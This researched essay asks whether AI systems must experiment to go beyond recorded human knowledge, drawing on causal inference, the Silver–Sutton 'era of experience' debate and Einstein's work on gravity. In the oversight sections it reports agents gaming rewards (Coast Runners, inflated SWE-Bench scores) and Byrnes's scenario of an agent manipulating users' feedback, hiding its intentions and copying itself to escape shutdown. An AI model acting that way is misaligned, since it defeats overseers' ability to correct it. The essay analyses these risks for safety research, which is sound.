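# Must AI systems run experiments to go beyond recorded human knowledge, and what would that mean for oversight?

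## Recorded data, experiments and three ways of going beyond the record

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as large language models, which learn by predicting text, get most of what they know from people. Developers train them on books, scientific papers, computer code, web pages and tables of measurements, and users give them more to read. The record is everything people have written down or measured that an AI system can train on or read. It is enormous, but reading more of it cannot turn up a measurement that nobody took. If chemists first made a drug last year, for example, nobody has yet seen what it does to a patient over twenty years.

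Scientists get past such limits partly by thinking and partly by experiment. People disagree about whether an AI system must also run experiments to know more than humans do. The answer matters for safety as well as science, because a system that runs experiments needs some way to act on the world, and the people responsible for it must then oversee its actions as well as its answers.

### Watching and intervening

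Observational data are collected without setting any of the variables. Hospital records, the usual example, show what happened after doctors and patients chose treatments for their own reasons. An intervention sets a variable on purpose, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. An experiment is an intervention, or a planned series of them, that someone carries out to learn from the result. In a randomised controlled trial, the standard experiment in medicine, researchers assign the treatment at random.

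A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. A thousand people have the same illness; half are otherwise healthy and half are frail. A drug on the market lowers the chance of recovery by five percentage points in both groups. The otherwise healthy patients are more willing to take medicine, so four in five of them take the drug, compared with one in five of the frail patients.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
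|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (500 people) | 400 | 340 (85%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Frail (500 people) | 100 | 45 (45%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All, choosing for themselves | 500 | 385 (77%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |
| All 1,000, with no choice | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be five percentage points lower than if no one did. But when people choose whether to take it, 77% of those who do recover, compared with 58% of those who don't, so anyone who looks only at those records may conclude that the drug raises recovery by 19 points.

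The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two questions apart. P(recovery | drug) is the probability of recovery among people who turn out to have taken the drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is, on the definition that Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives, the probability of recovery if someone enforced the treatment across the whole population. In the invented case:

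P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.77

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65

Both lines use the same recovery rates for the healthy (0.85) and the frail (0.45). Only the weights differ, because healthy people make up 80% of those who chose the drug but 50% of the population. Statisticians call this distortion confounding, which *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) defines as the discrepancy between the two quantities.

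A statistician with the whole table could calculate the 65% without a trial by changing the weights. If nobody had recorded who was frail, only the 77% and the 58% would remain, and those figures fit a helpful drug just as well as a harmful one. Even the reweighting assumes that no other difference between the patients affects both their choice and their recovery, which the statistician cannot confirm from the table. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that cannot be tested in observational studies.

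A variable can predict an outcome even when changing the variable would not affect the outcome. In an example from *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing them clean would not change anyone's risk. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof for a model of this kind, in which a hidden cause determines both X and Y. Finding that X equals 1 makes it certain that Y equals 1, but setting X to 1 does not change the probability that Y equals 1.

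Hormone treatment after the menopause is a real example. Observational studies in the 1980s and 1990s found much less heart disease among women who took it. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 analysis that pooled such studies put the relative risk at 0.66 for women on combined oestrogen and progestin, about a third below that of women who took no hormones. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of the combined hormones in over 16,000 women, reported a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29, meaning a rate 29% higher than on placebo. *Getting It Right* describes the women who had chosen to take hormones as generally leaner and better educated, and says they smoked less and exercised more. Belief in the treatment had been so firm that some critics thought the trial unethical, because half the women would miss the "known benefits".

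A trial tests only what its organisers chose to test, in the people they enrolled. Most of the women in the Women's Health Initiative started hormones long after the menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that later subgroup analyses suggested a different balance of risks for younger women. Coronary heart disease did not rise significantly in the part of the trial that tested oestrogen alone.

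### Passive and active learning

Learning is passive when someone or something else selected the data, and active when the learner chooses the next question, measurement or experiment. This differs from the distinction between observing and intervening. An astronomer who decides where to point the telescope tonight learns actively without intervening on anything in the sky. A student who reads the report of the hormone trial learns passively from other people's intervention. A language model is in the student's position. It chose none of the experiments described in its training data, but the many reports of them give it far more than observational data.

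In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast learning from observation with learning from action. Observation scales well to huge datasets and lets a system find abstract patterns. But a system that only observes has no built-in way to choose what data to get next, and it struggles to tell correlation from causation. Learning from action can produce new solutions, but it requires a very large number of attempts even on simple tasks. Developers of today's language models use both in a fixed order, starting with a massive phase of text prediction and then, in a separate phase, using human feedback to reward some outputs over others. According to the paper, the models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

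A passive learner can still learn to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an artificial world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as it could. The researchers trained a system purely to imitate recordings of the expert, leaving out every case in which D had any influence on E. They then tested it in episodes where D was the most important influence on E. The system ran the experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward.

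So a system can learn a method from a record of other people's experiments and apply it to facts outside that record. In follow-up tests, though, the system had to intervene in the new episodes because watching them was not enough. The test world was also much simpler than a laboratory, with five variables and a fixed routine for exploring it.

### Agents and predictors

An agent is a system that chooses actions for the effects it expects them to have. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: the range of actions the system can take, a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence. A chess program has a preference in this sense because it is designed to win.

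A predictor estimates how likely statements are, and its developers do not train it on the effects of its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training that uses a fixed dataset and a prior, which is a set of starting probabilities. Nothing that happens after the predictor gives an answer feeds back into its training. They call such a predictor disinterested because training does not reward it for the outcomes its predictions bring about. When asked what would follow from a course of action, it should return a probability, whether or not anyone likes the answer.

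A predictor can easily become an agent. According to Bengio and colleagues (2025), a model that has only learned the patterns of human text has no goals. Developers usually give it some through further training. Even without that training, a programmer can turn the model into part of an agent by placing it inside a scaffold, a program that supplies a goal and carries out what the model proposes. Some designers combine the two deliberately but keep the parts separate. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes to install a software patch, a predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer compares the forecast with safety thresholds before the patch can be installed. A predictor can also influence events on its own because people act on forecasts. For example, an election forecast can affect the result.

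### Three senses of "beyond the record"

When people say that an AI system will go beyond human knowledge, they may have any of three things in mind:

- (a) drawing out what the record already implies, as in a new proof;
- (b) learning facts that more watching would reveal;
- (c) learning facts that only an intervention would reveal.

A mathematician can prove a new theorem without measuring anything, by working out what follows from existing axioms. Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for doubt that shrinks with more computation rather than more data. An AI system can reduce this kind of doubt on a computer with no connection to the outside world.

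The hormone story is an example of this in empirical science too. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe how one of the original observational studies compared women already taking hormones with women who took none. Women whom the hormones had harmed early on were less likely to be in the study. When other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women just starting hormones with women not starting them, they found an increase in risk similar to the trial's, so the evidence of harm was already in the record. This example should not be given too much weight, because the second team already knew what the trial had found, and it is harder to choose the right analysis when nobody knows the answer.

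Other facts are missing from the record only because nobody has observed enough people or for long enough. Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar (2015), in *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, mention that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, occurs in one in 500,000 people who receive the flu vaccine. A study of a few thousand patients will almost certainly miss it, but a much larger set of records may show it. More observation can also expose a mistaken belief about causes. Elderly people who got the flu vaccine died less often than those who did not, so the vaccine seemed to protect them. Researchers then found the same difference in months without flu, most likely because the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with. To learn facts like these, an AI system needs new data and may gain a lot from choosing where to look, but nobody has to run an experiment.

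Other questions cannot be answered by observation alone. *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health* (Gray, 2026) describes a current example. Large sets of patient records associate semaglutide and similar drugs with a lower risk of dementia, but in two large trials semaglutide did not slow the decline of people who already had early Alzheimer's disease. These findings are compatible, because a drug could help prevent a disease without slowing it once it has begun. Whether the drugs prevent dementia is still unknown, and the records alone may never settle it if people who take the drugs differ from those who do not in ways that nobody recorded. Stina Börchers, first author of the review that Gray covers, says that future trials must show how early treatment would have to begin.

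The claim that AI must experiment is therefore weak for proofs and reanalyses, where thought and computation can be enough. It is stronger for facts that call for fresh observation, although these strictly require only data, which people can supply. For facts that only an intervention would reveal, the claim is close to true by definition, except that someone other than the AI system could intervene. The boundaries between these categories can also shift, because a question that seems to need a trial may turn out to need only a better analysis, as with the hormones.

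### Kinds of experiment

The experiments an AI system can run differ widely in how much they affect the outside world. The most accessible are experiments on software, in which the system changes a line of code, or the method for training a copy of itself, and measures what happens. These are real interventions, but on an isolated machine they need not affect anything outside it. They can have wider effects if the machine has a network connection or if people later use the newly trained copy.

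In a simulator, a system can try millions of actions without interacting with anything outside it. Dupoux and colleagues cite MuZero, a program that learned an internal simulation good enough to stand in for the real environment in video games and the board game Go. A simulated game of Go is as good as a real one because the rules are complete, but a simulated patient is only as good as the biology used to build it. An experiment on a simulated patient works out the consequences of what the simulator's builders already assumed or measured, so it goes beyond the record in sense (a).

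Laboratory experiments act on chemicals, cells and materials, so they interact with the outside world whether a person or a robot performs them. In an automated laboratory, machines carry out the experiments and software chooses some or all of them.

Experiments on people have the widest effects. They include drug trials and public policies, which Soumerai and colleagues call "huge real-world experiments" and which may affect tens of millions at once. Safety, law and ethics rule many of them out. At the smallest scale, a system on a sealed computer can still act on its operators through what it tells them, which Bengio and colleagues count among the actions open to such a system.

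### Four views

Views on whether AI must experiment fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that ability beyond the human level has to come from acting and observing the results. Dupoux and colleagues cite the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton for the worry that systems without such interaction cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge. The second holds that the record contains far more than people have drawn from it, so an AI system can get far beyond what anyone now knows through reasoning and computation. Bengio and colleagues take a third position, that science needs experiments but the AI system that designs them need not be an agent, because people can carry them out. The fourth holds that experiments in the physical world are slow, which gives people a chance to notice what an AI system is doing and step in.

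## The view that superhuman ability must come from acting and observing

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that the next generation of agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

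### From scarce data to grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems can learn many human skills competently by imitating people, but that a system that is already strong improves only with high-quality data. They think developers have used up most of that data or soon will. They also argue that more text of the same quality would not be enough, because existing data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that lie beyond what people now understand. That is true of measurements nobody has taken, but a proof nobody has found may still follow from what is already recorded.

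Developers could also have a model write its own training data. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that keeps improving will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for producing such data. They want a source of data that improves along with the learner. A program that plays a game against itself has such a source, because its opponent gets stronger as it does.

A learner also needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. When developers use human feedback, a person often reads several answers and picks the best. If the answer is a proposed experiment, the rater usually judges it before anyone has run it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say that it usually puts a ceiling on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. For example, if the rater is a chemist who wrongly believes a certain catalyst is useless, the system will lose reward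 for suggesting it and learn to stop.

They propose grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the environment that measure the effects of the agent's actions. A tutoring system could earn its reward from exam results, and a system for reducing global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert's score for the recipe would not count if it were given in advance, because the judgement has to come after the result. The system need not carry out the test itself. If the chemist tried the catalyst and reported the yield, the system would get a grounded reward without handling any chemicals.

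Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An AI system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. One trained on thinking from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Unless an AI agent also tests its ideas against reality, they warn, it will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

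The last item on their list is odd, since physicists still use quantum mechanics, but the general point is sound. The measurements of heat radiation and atomic spectra that led to quantum theory did not exist in Newton's time, and nobody could have recovered them by rereading Newton. The history is weaker evidence about who has to do the measuring, because some of the people who made the breakthroughs learned passively, from data others had collected. Johannes Kepler used positions Tycho Brahe had recorded to work out that planets move in ellipses, and Max Planck found the formula that began quantum theory by studying other physicists' measurements.

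### AlphaProof and the cost of trial and error

The main example in the essay is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it works. The developers combined a language model already trained on text with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one. The developers trained the model further on each proof or disproof that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems later.

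According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of those problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It had up to three days for a problem, longer than the students had, and people translated the problems into Lean for it.

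This example is good evidence for learning by trial. Human proofs were scarce, and a system that produced its own and had each one reliably checked went far beyond them. But Lean is a computer program, and running it is a calculation that reveals nothing about the outside world, so the example does not show that a system needs to act there. This distinction is easy to miss because Silver and Sutton use "environment" broadly enough to cover a proof checker, a materials simulator and a robotic arm in a laboratory.

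Silver and Sutton acknowledge a gap between simulation and reality. Earlier reinforcement-learning programs mastered games with one precisely defined reward, but did not progress to open-ended problems where it is unclear what to reward. They expect newer agents to handle such problems because these agents can operate computers and learn from a wide range of real-world signals.

Another obstacle is that physical experiments can be slow, expensive and risky. If each of AlphaProof's hundred million proofs had been a laboratory test lasting a day, a single bench would have needed about 270,000 years, and a thousand benches 270 years. Two physicists raised this problem on a panel with Silver in September 2025, as Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost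 free, but that experiments on a physical system always take time and money. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an AI system could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but one mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones.

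The essay contains a partial answer to the problem of cost. An agent can build a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of its actions, and use it to compare many plans before trying one. It can then use each real result to correct the model. This could greatly reduce the number of physical trials, but the agent would still need some to find out where its model is wrong.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to pursue this idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a company he founded in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kahn (2026) calls this Europe's largest ever seed investment and says the company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Four of its six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers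 to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, gives a more specific account in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. It describes a system that has no pre-training, does not imitate people, and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". This plan is more radical than AlphaProof, which started from a language model and human proofs. But if that world is a simulation, what the system learns there about chemistry or medicine will have the same limits as an experiment on a simulated patient.

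### What an isolated system would get better at

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that practice inside a data centre will not produce superhuman ability in every field. The essay responds to a common forecast that AI systems will take over AI research, each generation will build a better successor, and superintelligence will follow quickly with little contact with the outside world. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated system would need a score to tell whether its successor had improved. If it had only benchmarks, Reed argues, it would get better at benchmarks and only appear to approach superintelligence.

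One piece of evidence comes from SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI models can fix problems in real computer programs. Reed points out that the people who maintain those programs would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. A system could therefore raise its score without producing more usable fixes.

Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data do not exist in a usable form, so better algorithms for learning from existing data would not be enough. People have written plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but they seldom record each step as they do it. Training a model on such advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

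On this view, simulation would not fill the gap either. Drawing on an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed says that a market produces information that did not exist beforehand. Nobody knows exactly how customers will respond to a new product until someone offers it. This is the most convincing part of the case for real-world action, because offering the product is an intervention. Records of similar products can still help the system forecast the response.

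Much of the other missing information requires only observation. Reed mentions that an AI company could hire factory workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, which would give a passive learner a record of how they do their jobs. The argument is also weak in formal mathematics. If people stated the theorem correctly, a proof that Lean accepts is valid, however hard a system has optimised for acceptance. An isolated system can therefore make real progress in formal mathematics, and the dispute is about how much that progress transfers to other fields. Reed doubts that it transfers much, mainly because AI companies have not shown broad transfer from reinforcement learning and still build training tasks one by one. This evidence justifies doubt but does not establish a limit on future methods.

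An isolated system might also develop an excellent learning method and use it to learn everything else after leaving the data centre. Reed answers that it could not tell which method was best without testing them on a varied set of real problems. This reply seems weaker, because the system could compare methods on thousands of unfamiliar games and programs, and the one it chose would only need to work well enough outside rather than be the best one.

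### Fewer chances to intervene

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. The agents they describe would act on their own over long periods to reach distant goals, which by default gives people fewer chances to step in. Agents that move away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret.

They also claim some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, and it could notice that its behaviour was distressing people and change it. They suggest that because physical tests are slow, they may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

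Silver and Sutton's most detailed proposal is a reward that people can correct. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would try to raise the score, and the user's feedback would adjust how the network calculated it. If an agent with the goal of making paperclips began to use too many resources, signs of human concern would change its reward before it did serious damage. They say perfect alignment is not guaranteed, so the agent's goals might still differ from what people want.

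Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly from experience but expects this safety plan to fail. An agent with the fitness reward could score well by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding human feedback would not fix this, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the reward only selects a different combination of signals, and Byrnes argues that every combination would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously.

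Developers already deal with faulty rewards in simple systems. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent steered its boat in circles to collect points instead of following the course. Programmers can stop such an agent, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. Such an agent might hide its intentions, or copy itself to another computer before anyone could shut it down. The gradual correction Silver and Sutton describe works only if people notice mistakes while they can still reverse them.

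Byrnes sees less danger of this kind in the language models of 2025, because they learned most of their behaviour from human text. An agent that learns from rewards, by contrast, may understand what people want without caring about it. Because nobody had built such agents, the argument rests mostly on reasoning about how their algorithms work, and it does not show that every possible reward would fail. Byrnes thinks a safe design probably exists but says nobody has found one.

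One way to reduce the risk is to keep human judgement in the reward. Other DeepMind researchers have studied a method called MONA, which rewards an agent for short-term results and for steps that an overseer approves in advance. This safeguard discourages long-term strategies that people do not understand. Silver and Sutton think judging steps in advance limits what agents can achieve, and they want agents to discover strategies that people would not have thought of. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that human-level AI will probably need long-term goals.

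## The view that the record holds far more than people have drawn from it

Silver and Sutton expect a system that learns only from human data to stay close to what people already know. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Their main point is that people have drawn out only a small part of what their data imply, so a better reasoner could learn a great deal from the same data. They accept that even a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for an experiment, though they list several ways to replace or speed up tests.

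### Predicting Tycho Brahe

In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that language models can become more capable than the people whose writing they learn to predict. Their example is Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose measurements Kepler used.

A system trained on texts from before 1601, including Brahe's journal, would have to predict each position of Mars he recorded. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but about every two years it turns back for some weeks. The system would score better if it could tell exactly when this would happen, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it captured how planets move. Brahe never found the law behind this motion, but that would not prevent the system from learning it, because the positions he recorded depended on how the planets actually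 moved.

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Text on the internet includes the results of scientific experiments, news of events nobody foresaw, and probably lists that give a number followed by its two prime factors. A person can write the entry "10,403, 101, 103" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a system that sees 10,403 first has to factor it to predict the rest.

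This shows that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. A system might still not find the laws, because training rewards accurate predictions however the system makes them. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the planets fairly well with combinations of circles, and a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers might do something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a note that language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. They thought the models of 2025 were "not quite there yet", and they defend only the principle.

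How much physics a system could learn from the journal also depends on how precise Brahe's measurements were. Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best circular model missed some of Brahe's positions by eight arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and he trusted Brahe's measurements to be more accurate than that. If they had been less precise, he might have kept circular orbits. Einstein's correction to the orbit of Mercury, the planet it affects most, adds up to about 11 arcseconds in 25 years, which is less than a fifth of an arcminute, and Brahe's best measurements were accurate to about one arcminute. A system predicting the journal would therefore have had a reason to discover Kepler's ellipses but almost none to discover general relativity.

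### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a much bolder claim. In the story, people as gifted as Einstein are a thousand times more common than in reality. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change carries one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture of another universe. They have ten years to think before the next picture arrives. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what it will show. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity outwits them.

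Yudkowsky concludes from the story that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that a perfect reasoner watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not yet prefer the theory to Newton's.

Yudkowsky's imagined reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every theory a computer program could express. It gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, then adjusts the probabilities as data arrive. Each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but repeated halving quickly narrows a large set of theories. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates that picking out one theory from 100 million takes at least 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A photograph contains millions of bits, and the equations of general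 relativity fit on one line.

But most of those bits concern other things. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example. If someone with three siblings mentions that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence could work out the sex of the third from that statement. Yudkowsky's story includes the same limit, that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

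The pseudonymous physicist titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a reasoner might work out from a few frames that the apple is a solid object accelerating downwards, but could not tell why. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicately suspended rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure this attraction in a laboratory.

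The frames could also have come from a camera on an accelerating spaceship. This is hard to rule out, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody inside a small closed room can tell steady acceleration from gravity. Yudkowsky may have meant only that general relativity would be among the theories the reasoner considered. That is plausible, but so would countless wrong theories, and the frames could not show which was right.

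*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* adds a second objection, that a conclusion can follow from the data and still take too long to work out. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but a computer that tried every order would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. The essay argues that discovering gravity must also take some minimum number of steps, each using concepts the learner already has. But programs that rule out whole groups of routes at once have solved the problem for more than 80,000 points. Better methods can make a calculation far shorter, and nobody knows the minimum number of steps for a discovery in physics. AI systems have also recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

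This second objection is strongest against a system that starts from nothing. As one reader commented, the people in the story have all their existing science and spend decades on a few pictures. An AI system trained on the record would also start with many concepts. Even so, the people in the story need new data. After years of thought they still have two leading theories, and they use the first 128 bits of the second picture to decide between them. Later they read the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments that others have done.

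### What Einstein started from

General relativity is the best historical case for the view that thinking can replace experiments. Einstein presented the theory in November 1915, and in May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse to check whether the Sun's gravity bent their light as he predicted. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse to accept the theory, because it already explained Mercury's orbit.

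The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, shifts slightly with each orbit. According to Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, the pull of the other planets explained more than 500 arcseconds of this movement per century, leaving a gap of 45 arcseconds, give or take five. General relativity adds a shift given by

shift per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

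where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century. Scientists already had good values for all of these quantities, so Einstein could not adjust any of them to get the right answer.

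Scientists often give a theory less credit for explaining old data than for predicting new data. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule a crutch for people who are prone to hindsight bias and may adjust their theories to fit the data. They have a point here, because the formula left nothing to adjust. But Mercury's orbit alone could not have singled out the theory. If wrong theories were equally likely to predict any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, one in ten would have matched the observed shift within the astronomers' margin of error. Such a match provides little more than three bits of evidence, far fewer than the 27 needed to choose among 100 million theories.

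Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that Einstein got the rest from other laws of physics. Einstein worked out what a law of gravity should look like by studying what the known laws had in common, and he used Mercury's orbit only to check the answer. On this account, Einstein still relied on data but used it far more efficiently than other people did.

*The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, from the Einstein Papers Project, recounts that Einstein was already hoping in 1907 that a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso did the calculation with an earlier version of the theory. Their first result was 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used the wrong mass for the Sun. With the right mass it would have been 18, less than half of what they needed. Janssen and Renn report that Einstein kept quiet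 about this result and went on working on the theory. In November 1915, after he had dropped the theory, he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for dropping it.

Einstein spent more than two years on a wrong theory, and an observation helped persuade him to abandon it. This counts against the idea that he succeeded through faultless reasoning alone. But the example still supports the view that the record holds far more than people have drawn from it, because astronomers had measured the shift long before and nobody had to measure it again.

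The theory also rested on experiments. Einstein and Grossmann (1913), in *Outline of a Generalized Theory of Relativity*, start from the principle that an object's inertial mass (how strongly it resists acceleration) is exactly proportional to its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it). The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had tested this by hanging different materials from a sensitive balance. Gravity pulls on the materials in proportion to their gravitational mass, while the outward force from the Earth's rotation depends on their inertial mass. Einstein and Grossmann explain that if the ratio of the two masses differed between materials, the combined force on each would point in a slightly different direction and the balance would twist, but Eötvös found no twist.

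These experiments did not give Einstein the idea. According to the Einstein Papers Project, he still had not heard of them in July 1912. People had known since Galileo that heavy and light objects fall alike, but Eötvös gave Einstein much better grounds for treating the rule as exact. Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, drew on Maxwell's equations, which summarise decades of laboratory work with magnets and electric currents. Yudkowsky and Soares admire how little data Einstein used, but the data included some of the most careful experiments of the previous century, so he had much more to work from than observations of planets and falling apples.

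Einstein also searched old eclipse photographs for signs of bent starlight, then helped organise an expedition to observe an eclipse in 1914. The Einstein Papers Project notes that neither effort produced the evidence, which came only in 1919. The record could not supply it, so he needed a new observation, though not an experimental intervention.

Generalising from a famous success is also risky. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Einstein's Arrogance*, objected that most theorists believe they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky partly agrees, warning readers to remember the many cases in which armchair reasoning failed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. This would be a fairer test because it would not depend on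 choosing a successful case afterwards.

### When too many theories fit

The solar system is unusually easy to reason about, because one force dominates and astronomers can measure the results very precisely. A human body has thousands of interacting parts, and patients with the same disease respond differently to the same drug. Suppose each patient's outcome matches the right answer to a yes-or-no question only 60% of the time. Each outcome then carries at most

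1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

so collecting 27 bits would take more than 900 patients. If the records are also confounded, even a million more of the same kind might not be enough.

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the same forum as Yudkowsky's, argues that practice is useful only for learning how a domain works, and that someone who already understands the domain can do without it. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing any games.

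One commenter replied that drug companies already use machine learning to choose promising molecules, and that most of these drugs still fail, many of them in tests on rats and mice. Another said that even a perfect reasoner could not play pinball expertly on an unfamiliar table from a photograph, because the photograph would not show every worn bumper and bump in the surface. It would have to play some games or scan the table with sensors. The essay's defence is that scanning the table is not practice. That is true, but the scan would still supply data that were not in the record.

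The best counterexample in that discussion is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had long been unable to reliably work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and AlphaFold largely solved the problem using data they already had. Existing data can therefore contain undiscovered answers in biology too. But AlphaFold, like Einstein, relied on other people's experiments, which had determined the more than 100,000 protein structures in its data.

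### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published research could also contain a medical idea that nobody had stated. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". An essay for the OECD by Smalheiser and others describes several ways it can arise. For example, the relevant article may be in a journal that nobody reads, or the pieces of an argument may be in different articles whose authors do not know of each other.

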